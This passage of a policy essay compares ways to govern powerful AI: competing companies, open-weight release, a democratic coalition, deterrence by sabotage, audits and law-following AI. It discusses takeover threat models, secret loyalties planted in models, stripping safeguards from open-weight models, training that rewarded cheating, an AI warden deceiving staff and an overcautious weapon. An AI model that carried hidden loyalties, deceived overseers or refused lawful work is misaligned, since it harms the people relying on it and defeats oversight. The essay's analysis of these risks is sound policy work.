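For example, suppose a company is one month ahead of its closest competitor and finds a fault that would take three months to fix. If it stops to fix the fault while the competitor carries on, it ends up two months behind. With a lead of six months, it could fix the fault and still be three months ahead. But a company six months ahead is harder for others to check. A longer lead therefore reduces the risk of an accident but increases the risk of a takeover.

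A law can avoid this trade-off by making every company do the same work. If all of them must spend three months on testing, the leader is still one month ahead. The law wouldn't bind foreign companies, though. If Chinese developers were nine months behind, a three-month wait would cut the American lead to six, so the government could require only a few such delays before the lead was gone.

Companies also sometimes compete to be safer. They have reasons to look for faults in each other's models and publish their own safety research, and some customers will pay for a more reliable product. But customers can reward safety only if they can recognise it, and few could have known that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded cheating.

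Forethought suggests other rules to stop one company from pulling far ahead. The leading company could be required to sell cheap access to models almost as good as its best one, or to sell competitors the parameters of models trained with a tenth of the computing power. Keeping companies close together also makes them hurry, so these rules would work best alongside a ban on training a much more capable model without a central body's approval.

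Rivalry does less to restrain the state, which can turn to a more willing supplier, as the Pentagon did when Anthropic refused its terms.

### The case for many AIs

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, wants AI to be as widely available as possible. He was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and grew up with family stories about a government that lied to its citizens. In a November interview in *Plural AI* (Naam, 2026), he compares AI to the printing press rather than to nuclear weapons. Pope Alexander VI argued in 1501 that the Church had to control the presses because they could spread evil as well as good. Naam thinks the pope was right to be afraid, but only for the Church, because Luther soon used the presses to break its monopoly.

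Naam thinks several competing AI companies are much safer than one, and that open-weight models add further protection. He wants people to use models from different developers to check each other's output. He also thinks broad access is the best way to give hospitals, small firms and other defenders the tools to secure their systems. He expects break-ins to get worse in the near term because attackers adapt faster, but thinks defenders have the advantage in the long run. He adds that many of today's attackers use closed models whose safeguards they have bypassed.

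This argument is good for software but weaker for biology, where defense is harder. The comparison with printing also leaves out the main fear about powerful AI, that it might guide someone through making a virus.

In an earlier essay, *Two AI futures to choose from*, Naam concedes that a world with many AIs will have accidents and deliberate misuse. He puts the burden of proof on people who want a single controller, because more than a century of history supports the fear of concentrated power, while the fear of runaway AI depends largely on thought experiments. One reader replied by asking him to imagine a world with "a wonderful diversity" of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. History is less reassuring than Naam suggests, since private killers in the past did limited damage mainly because they lacked the means to do more.

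In the interview, Naam says he would change his mind if he believed that an AI model "by itself could pose a material extinction risk". Taken literally, this test would exclude a model that helped a terrorist kill ten million people, because the model wouldn't have acted by itself and humanity would survive. The test suits people who mainly fear loss of control, but not those who mainly fear private misuse.

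The computer scientist Boaz Barak makes a more cautious case in Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (July 2026). In the 1960s, many people on the left hated computers as expensive machines that served big companies and the military. Some Californian hobbyists thought small, cheap computers could set people free instead, and their work led to the personal computer. Barak admits AI is moving the other way, because developers make models more intelligent by using more data, electricity and chips. He worries that power will therefore become concentrated unless people deliberately prevent it.

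Barak, who works on AI safety, accepts that the risks are real. But he points out that Soviet spies were also real in the McCarthy years, as were terrorists when the US National Security Agency was spying on citizens, and that Americans later decided they had given up too much freedom. He thinks nobody should have a monopoly on intelligence, including a well-meaning AI. He also doubts that a centralised project would ever lead to a decentralised future, and compares it to bloody revolutions, which often end in authoritarian rule.

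Barak doesn't say which models the public should get or how to keep power spread out when the best systems need enormous data centres. His warning about overreaction is also easier to accept when a government could recover from underestimating the threat, as it usually can with a spy ring. An engineered epidemic may kill millions of people before the government can recover from its mistake.

### A published model cannot be recalled

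The hardest problem with wide access is that nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released. Anthropic could obey the government's order of 12 June, which Graylin and Rosenwasser describe, because the two models it covered were closed. If they had been open-weight, Anthropic could not have recalled the copies that people worldwide already had.

Safeguards on open-weight models don't last either. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that copies of a released model spread quickly and that removing its safeguards takes little money or skill. Hugging Face hosts thousands of open-weight models without their safeguards, including hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a copy to be malicious and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. The test was sensible, but OpenAI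 judged the result itself. Özcan and colleagues want shared standards for releasing open-weight models and more research into removing dangerous knowledge from them. Critics say that current removal methods damage useful abilities or are easy to get around.

Supporters of open-weight models answer that bad people will get them anyway, so good people should have them too. They also argue that people who run a model on their own computers own it, whereas a company can change or withdraw the closed models it rents out. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, backed open weights in a letter in July 2026. Anthropic didn't sign, and said it supported open-weight models without dangerous capabilities.

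That freedom is valuable, but Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that no law can both allow anyone to publish any model and prevent catastrophic misuse. He is right about models that are dangerous enough. A law can still allow anyone to publish weaker models, because publishing them does little harm.

Developers have a reason to wait before publishing a model, because they can always publish it later but can't take it back. Even Aschenbrenner expects people to keep publishing models a couple of years behind the best ones. But open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by months, and one country can't lengthen that delay alone while developers abroad keep publishing.

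Giving a single public project control of all powerful AI may be just as hard to reverse. Voters can remove a government that regulates five companies badly, but they might not be able to remove one that owned the only powerful AI and had automated its police.

### One coalition, rival blocs or deterrence

The same choice exists between countries. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build AGI might end up ruling the world. The project's board would decide whom the AI obeyed. If the AI then improved itself very quickly, the project could build an army, disarm other countries and stop others from catching up. Forethought considers this speculative but plausible. It thinks a private company is the least likely to end up ruling the world, because its own government could seize it first.

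If the first project might become a world government, Forethought thinks it should belong to a coalition of democracies rather than to a company or a single country, so that if one member turned authoritarian, the others could resist it. Forethought would leave out the rest of the world partly because the United States would be unlikely to give up so much power. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join the coalition, the figure was 31%.

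Members would have fixed shares of the vote, because otherwise a country could gain power by creating millions of digital citizens. The arrangement would expire after some years, so that people could design a permanent one once they knew more. The coalition would share the benefits with outsiders and promise to respect their sovereignty, which might make them less likely to steal the model or attack the project.

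This is consistent with Forethought's earlier doubts about a single Western project, because the later note is only about what would be desirable if a world government were a serious possibility. But a vote protects a member only if that member has some way to enforce it. Aschenbrenner also wants an alliance of democracies, with the data centres in the United States. An American president could then ignore the other members unless they controlled something he needed, such as the equipment for making chips. Bostrom's surveillance scheme would also need a world authority, and has the same weakness.

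A world of rival blocs would have no single ruler, but each bloc would have a reason to rush AI development, and each government could use its rivals as an excuse for tighter control at home. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose stabilising this rivalry through deterrence. If one state seemed close to dominating the others with AI, its rivals would sabotage its efforts. They might start by secretly interfering with that state's training runs, and could go as far as bombing its data centres. Because every state would expect this, none would try to dominate. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They oppose an American Manhattan Project for AI because it would alarm China and invite sabotage.

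Deterrence works only if rivals notice in time. Unlike a missile launch, an improvement in software may not be visible. At the ninefold pace Davidson thinks possible, a project would make 27 months of progress in the three months a rival might take to notice and decide what to do. A false alarm could also start a war. Like nuclear deterrence, the threat of sabotage wouldn't protect citizens from their own government. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deal with terrorists separately, by denying them advanced chips and the parameters of dangerous models. That would rule out publishing the most capable models.

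### The arrangements compared

Having several regulated companies hold powerful AI is the best default, mainly because a government can still merge them or allow them to publish their models later, while the other two arrangements are much harder to undo. This default would become a bad choice if one company pulled far ahead, or if competition made the companies so careless that they kept losing control of their models. The ratings in the table are judgements rather than measurements.

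| | Danger from the state | Danger from a developer | Private misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One public project** | High. The government controls the only leading model, and no competitor can expose a secret loyalty or offer citizens an equally good AI. | Low to medium. No company can use a lead against the state, but the project's managers could still build in a loyalty to themselves or cause an accident. | Low while the model stays secret. A theft could spread the best model in the country. |
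| **Several regulated companies** | Medium. Companies can refuse or publicise an abusive request, but the government can look for a more willing supplier. | Medium. Customers can switch and competitors can check each other, unless one company gets far ahead. Competition also encourages haste. | Medium. Companies can block dangerous requests and ban users, but only until open-weight models catch up. |
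| **Wide access** | Medium. Citizens can use good AI to resist or expose officials, but the state has more computers and weapons, and an attack could give it a reason for emergency rule. | Low to medium. No company can withhold AI from everyone else, but the owners of the largest data centres can still run far more copies. | High. Anyone can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the model after an attack. |

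## Which institutions would guard against all three?

Competing companies need a regulator, but a regulator powerful enough to stop a dangerous model can also misuse that power. Madison wanted every officeholder to face someone with the means and the motive to resist him. One way to apply his idea to an AI safeguard is to ask whom the safeguard restrains, who gains power from it, and what happens if the people enforcing it start serving someone they should restrain.

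A licence for powerful models restricts developers and gives power to the licensing office. A company that captured the office could keep out its competitors, and a president who captured it could decide which companies survived. Air filters in schools restrict nobody, and the worst a corrupt official could do with them is waste money. Most proposals fall between these two in how badly they could be abused.

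### Checks on private users

Screening DNA orders does best among the binding measures against private misuse. A law would require a few dozen companies to compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. The government would gain the power to write the list. A corrupt official could use that power to hold up a laboratory's work or let a friend's order through, but not to read anyone's messages.

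Checking who may use the best AI models gives more power to whoever does the checking, because they can turn down a newspaper or an opposition party as easily as a criminal. Published criteria and a right of appeal would help. Letting each company run its own checks would also help, because a customer refused by one company could try another.

The American review of new models does badly on this point because its rules are secret, and a company can't easily challenge a decision made under rules it has never seen. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that companies working with open-weight models didn't know whether they could submit them. Some feared that customers would move to closed models that looked "government-approved".

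Staged access means giving a dangerous capability to some people before others. Forethought would vary the order with the capability:

- Tools for finding security flaws would go first to the people who protect critical systems, while several parties watched to make sure that they repaired the flaws instead of exploiting them.
- Few people would have tools for designing weapons, but more than one government body would oversee their use.
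- A developer's employees and auditors would share its best AI for AI research, so that nobody could build a secret loyalty that the others lacked the skill to find.
- Strategic advice would usually go to everyone. If that was too dangerous, it would still go to all political parties.

Forethought's firmest advice is never to let only one actor have a dangerous capability. Sharing access adds little risk of private misuse if the group stays fairly small. In the model used earlier to compare the risks, 10,000 vetted users added only 0.01% a year to the chance of a catastrophe, and a group that size could include several agencies, competing companies and politicians from every party. Staged access and customer checks do not restrict an open-weight model after its release.

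### Looking inside a developer

Since tests of a model's answers can miss a secret loyalty, Forethought wants auditors to examine the model's inner workings, its training data, the code used to make it, and the record of who changed that code and when. When training ended, the developer would also compute a digital fingerprint of the model, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the parameters, and store it in several places. Comparing fingerprints later would reveal tampering, but not a loyalty planted during training.

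To make planting one harder, Forethought would split the work among separate teams and have several people review all the code. Suppose each team has a one in 20 chance of going along with a dishonest order. If the order needs three independent teams, the chance that all of them agree is one in 8,000. The teams are less independent if the chief executive who gives the order also appoints their managers, so outsiders have to check the arrangement too.

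Audits constrain developers, but they also give power to auditors, who may come to depend on the companies they inspect. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks that sold mortgage bonds paid the agencies that rated them, and many bonds with top ratings turned out to be nearly worthless. AI companies that chose and paid their own auditors could capture them in the same way. A public body could assign auditors instead and pay them from a levy on all developers, but a president who controlled that body could send friendly auditors to one company and hostile ones to another.

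Embedded evaluators work inside a developer for weeks or months, with access close to that of its staff. METR's study of Anthropic came close to this and showed the main weakness of the arrangement, which is that the company can redact important evidence. A legal right of entry would prevent a company from ending an inspection it disliked. But the evaluators would also learn what the company's unreleased models could do, which would be valuable to a government looking for new weapons. Forethought therefore wants this information to go to legislators from all major parties and independent experts, as well as the executive.

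Whistleblower protection is harder to abuse, because it only lets employees report what they know. But a developer that automates its research will have fewer employees who could notice a crime. Forethought suggests keeping separate human teams in charge of different stages of development, even when AI could do all the work. It also suggests having AI systems alert independent people if anyone asks for help with a coup. An executive who could retrain the systems could stop these alerts, so they work only alongside controls on retraining.

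### Cotra's two rules

Cotra would require developers to sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants to buy it. She would also require them to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly training them differently. Someone outside the company would need to verify that it follows both rules.

Cotra's rule on sales would prevent exclusive access, but it conflicts with the case for keeping some models from the public. Under the rule, Anthropic would have had to sell Mythos Preview to everyone, despite its ability to find security flaws, or stop using it internally. A softer version could let a company sell such a model only to several independent organizations, including some of its competitors, until defenders had time to prepare.

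A company could also obey the rule without giving up much power. If it kept 95% of its computers for itself and sold time on the rest, it could run 19 times as many copies of the model as all its customers together. The rule would therefore need to limit the share of its computing power that a leading developer could keep for its own use.

Washington's 30-day review may restrict internal use more directly. Fortune, citing Axios, reports that a company's employees would have limited access to a model while the government examined it, and that reviewers would keep detailed records of who used it. Limiting employees' access would matter a great deal if AI research sped up. At nine times today's pace, a company that used its new model freely during the review could make as much progress as it now makes in nine months. But the limit would also give officials a month with a model that its makers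 could hardly use, which is another kind of exclusive access unless someone outside the executive branch can read the records.

Cotra's rule on obedience gives power to whoever makes and interprets the law.

### AI that refuses illegal orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes what such obedience would involve. A law-following AI serves its employer loyally but refuses to break the law for them. The paper contrasts it with an "AI henchman", which considers the law only when a crime might get its employer into trouble.

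They think the difference matters most in government, because officials who break the law can go to prison or be sued, and AI can't. In their example, a prisoner needs daily medicine to save his sight. A warden who wants to punish him forges a doctor's order to stop the medicine, which permanently damages his eyes. The prisoner can sue a human warden under federal civil rights law, and the state will probably pay. If an AI runs the prison and does the same thing, he can't sue it, because the statute applies only to persons. The medical staff aren't liable because the AI deceived them, and the state may be immune from lawsuits, which could leave him with no remedy.

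O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to the developer's own values because citizens have more say over laws. The public can vote out legislators who pass bad laws, and courts can settle disputes about what a law means, but there is no similar procedure for settling disputes about ethics. In 2024 Google's image generator produced racially diverse German soldiers from 1943, and many people concluded that a few employees' politics had shaped the product.

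To enforce the idea, they suggest testing AI agents before a government uses them and rejecting those that score too low. Courts could cancel official orders issued by an AI henchman, and Congress could let the henchman's victims sue the federal government. Special chips might run only certified agents. They are much less sure about requiring approval for private AI, because that could restrict innovation and personal freedom.

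O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, points out that the law imposes duties on persons, so AI agents at present have no legal duties to follow. Legislators would first have to create them. At a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025, some scholars worried that creating such duties would draw attention away from the developers who should take the blame. Others thought it would be unfair to judge an AI without giving it some procedural rights, such as a right to counsel. But according to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, few of them disputed that the threat of lawsuits will deter a government's AI less than it deters human officials.

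Strict obedience to every law can also do harm, so an AI would need to treat murder very differently from jaywalking. In the workshop report's military example, an overcautious weapon refuses to attack a lawful target and endangers the soldiers relying on it. And developers still can't reliably make AI follow any set of rules, as the break-ins of 2026 showed.

When the law is unclear, an AI could predict what a court would decide. O'Keefe and colleagues find this appealing but warn that many limits on the executive branch are unlikely ever to reach a court. They also say that the AI's prediction must not take into account its own ability to bribe a judge, hide evidence or obtain a presidential pardon. Otherwise, it might treat any crime as legal if the president had promised to pardon it.

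### A ruler who writes the law

The hardest case for law-following AI is a ruler who changes the law before giving the order. On 23 March 1933 the German parliament voted 444 to 94 to let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it, including laws that departed from the constitution. The Communist members were in prison, in hiding or abroad, and Nazi paramilitaries surrounded the rest. An AI trained to obey German law would have had to decide whether that vote was valid. If it predicted what judges would say, it would probably have obeyed the cabinet, since German courts accepted the new law. It would have overruled both parliament and the courts if it had relied on its own judgement and refused.

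O'Keefe and colleagues base their argument about legitimacy on laws made in a republic. In an autocracy, law-following AI would enforce the ruler's decrees more reliably than human officials, who sometimes ignore violations. Even in a democracy, some steps towards a coup may be legal. Forethought gives the example of planting a secret loyalty, which lawmakers may need to prohibit separately.

A partial remedy is to make a few laws harder to change. Sweden amends its constitution by passing the same text twice, with a general election in between. Military AI could treat changes to the rules on elections, courts and the domestic use of force as invalid until they had passed a similar procedure. This would have delayed Hitler's cabinet, but a ruler who could rig the election or retrain the AI would still succeed.

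O'Keefe and colleagues don't want the law to be the only constraint on an AI, so it could also refuse a few orders that are legal but monstrous, such as an order to massacre civilians. Someone would have to list those orders, and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon showed how hard governments will fight over even two such limits. A list passed by the legislature would be easier to defend than one written by a company.

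### Restraining the state

A law against mass surveillance binds officials and gives power to judges, but it works badly if the judges hear only one side. From 2006 a secret American court repeatedly approved the bulk collection of citizens' phone records. Edward Snowden's leaks made this public in 2013, and two years later an ordinary appeals court ruled that the law used to justify it had never allowed it. Congress then ended the programme and had the secret court appoint outside lawyers to raise privacy objections in important cases. A law on AI surveillance should include such lawyers from the start and cover data that agencies can already buy or collect legally.

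Buying critical systems from several suppliers protects well against a single developer. Forethought recommends that armies build their AI with models from several independent developers, so that a secret loyalty in one model wouldn't control every system and the other models might detect it. Using several suppliers does little to restrain a president, because all their robots may follow the same chain of command. So Forethought also recommends that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders would go through several officers, or need approval from several senior officials and perhaps a judge.

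Under these rules, an army that needs three signatures may react too slowly to an attack. The requirement could apply only to operations inside the country, where a coup would take place and a few hours' delay is usually less dangerous. Someone might still label a coup as defence against a foreign attack, so whether the machines require the signatures would have to depend on where they are and whom they are facing, rather than on the order's stated purpose.

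Procurement contracts may be the quickest way to introduce such rules. Forethought thinks contracts between companies and governments are relatively practical and could address a significant part of the danger, especially if each side could veto the most dangerous projects. But the parties to a contract can agree to change it, and the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic do so.

### The laws and promises of late 2026

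The EU's AI Act has the strongest binding rules. It requires safety testing and incident reporting for the most powerful models (CGTN, 2026). Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, testing models itself, ordering companies to restrict or withdraw them, and imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The Commission would be harder to capture than a ministry because no single president controls it and companies can challenge its decisions in court. But the Act exempts military and national security uses, and largely leaves out models that a company uses only internally. It therefore protects better against private misuse and careless releases than against a government or a developer with a secret model.

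California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report a catastrophic danger. As passed, it defines incidents so narrowly that many of the year's break-ins might not have counted, because nobody was hurt. AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes President Trump's attempt to weaken such state laws. He created a task force to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold federal money, including broadband funding, from states that kept them. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but the threat may discourage states from passing new ones.

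Federal safeguards are mostly promises. After Trump signed the voluntary review of new models in June, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, called it a step in the right direction but said the government needed the power to block systems that posed "an unacceptable national security risk". The White House accord that Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September does not give the government that power. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that the accord seems to have no legal force and that Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI.

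The companies agreed to outside audits. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, independent auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. Such an audit would catch a model that broke into other people's computers by accident. It could miss a secret loyalty to the chief executive who ordered it, because the model would be working as intended. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies have promised to set up internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026. An independent committee will judge whether they are keeping to the accord. The companies want it to meet by 31 January 2027, so it is too early to tell how independent it will be.

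The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, coordinates the government's work on AI and reports to him and his chief of staff. El Cronista found no statement of its powers and no role for it in enforcing the accord. Its head, Jay Clayton, is also the director of national intelligence, so the same official would coordinate AI policy and oversee agencies that could use AI for surveillance. Another member, Emil Michael, wrote the memo calling Anthropic a hostile party, so companies that want fair treatment from the Force have reason to avoid offending the Pentagon.

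The Justice Department announced its own task force in November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes the department's list of threats, which covers foreign states, criminal organisations, and individuals and companies that break the law, but doesn't mention American agencies. Prosecutors should tell the task force, when it asks, before they open an investigation involving AI or file charges. Advance notice may prevent two offices from pursuing the same case, but it gives senior officials an early chance to stop a case against a friendly company.

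Anthropic's draft bill would let regulators block models, but only those that exceed its thresholds for casualties or damage. These narrow grounds make it harder for officials to block a model because they dislike the company that made it. The thresholds also exclude models that are dangerous in other ways, such as one with a secret loyalty or one used to track the opposition, which might injure nobody until it was too late.

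### A regulator who answers to the president

Suppose Congress passes a law like this and lets the president appoint and dismiss the regulator. A developer submits a model that is excellent at analysing intercepted messages, and testers find that it can also guide a beginner through making a virus. The president wants the model for domestic surveillance and tells the regulator not to interfere.

| Safeguard | Does it hold? |
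|---|---|
| The regulator *may* block a dangerous model | No. He can lawfully do nothing. |
| The regulator *must* block it if the tests show a defined danger | Yes, if someone has the right to sue and officials still obey judges. |
| The president can dismiss the regulator only for misconduct | Weakly. In 2025 Trump dismissed a member of the Federal Trade Commission who had this protection, and the Supreme Court let him keep her out of office while she sued. |
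| Legislators from both parties receive the test results | Partly. They can publicise the danger and withhold money, if they have the votes. |
| The developer refuses to sell the model | Weakly. The regulator can delay its next model, and another company may agree to sell. |
| The government buys from several suppliers | No. This protects the president from a disloyal company, and does nothing to restrain him. |
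| The model refuses illegal orders | Yes, until the government obtains the parameters and trains the refusals away, or changes the law. |
| Companies screen DNA orders and schools filter their air | Yes. These reduce the harm if the model escapes, whatever the president decides. |

The president can also get exclusive access to a model without interfering with the regulator. If the regulator blocks the model's public release on safety grounds and the law doesn't cover government use, the developer can still give it to an intelligence agency. This is even better for the president than interfering, because he can truthfully say that he followed the experts' advice. A law that lets officials block a model should therefore stop the government from using it too, unless someone outside the executive approves an exception.

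Suppose an exception needs approval from the regulator, a legislative committee and a court. In this invented example, the regulator gives in to the president 80% of the time, the committee 50% and the court 20%. If they decide independently, the president gets an improper exception 8% of the time, instead of 80% with the regulator alone. If his party controls the committee and it always gives in, he gets one 16% of the time. But if each body also wrongly refuses one proper request in ten, about 27% of proper requests will fail. That seems acceptable for a few exceptional models, but the process would be far too slow and strict for ordinary ones.

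None of this helps if the president controls all three bodies or ignores them. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards on the way to seizing power. But it argues that some cannot be removed by any one person, and that others will be harder to remove if they work efficiently and their supporters have argued for them convincingly. It adds that leaders may never consider a coup if they see no clear opportunity for one.

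Forethought also argues that powerful people have a reason to accept limits now, while nobody knows who will control the strongest AI. A president who leaves office in January 2029 may hand these tools to an opponent, and a competitor may overtake a chief executive's company. The argument is weaker for a leader who doesn't expect to leave office.
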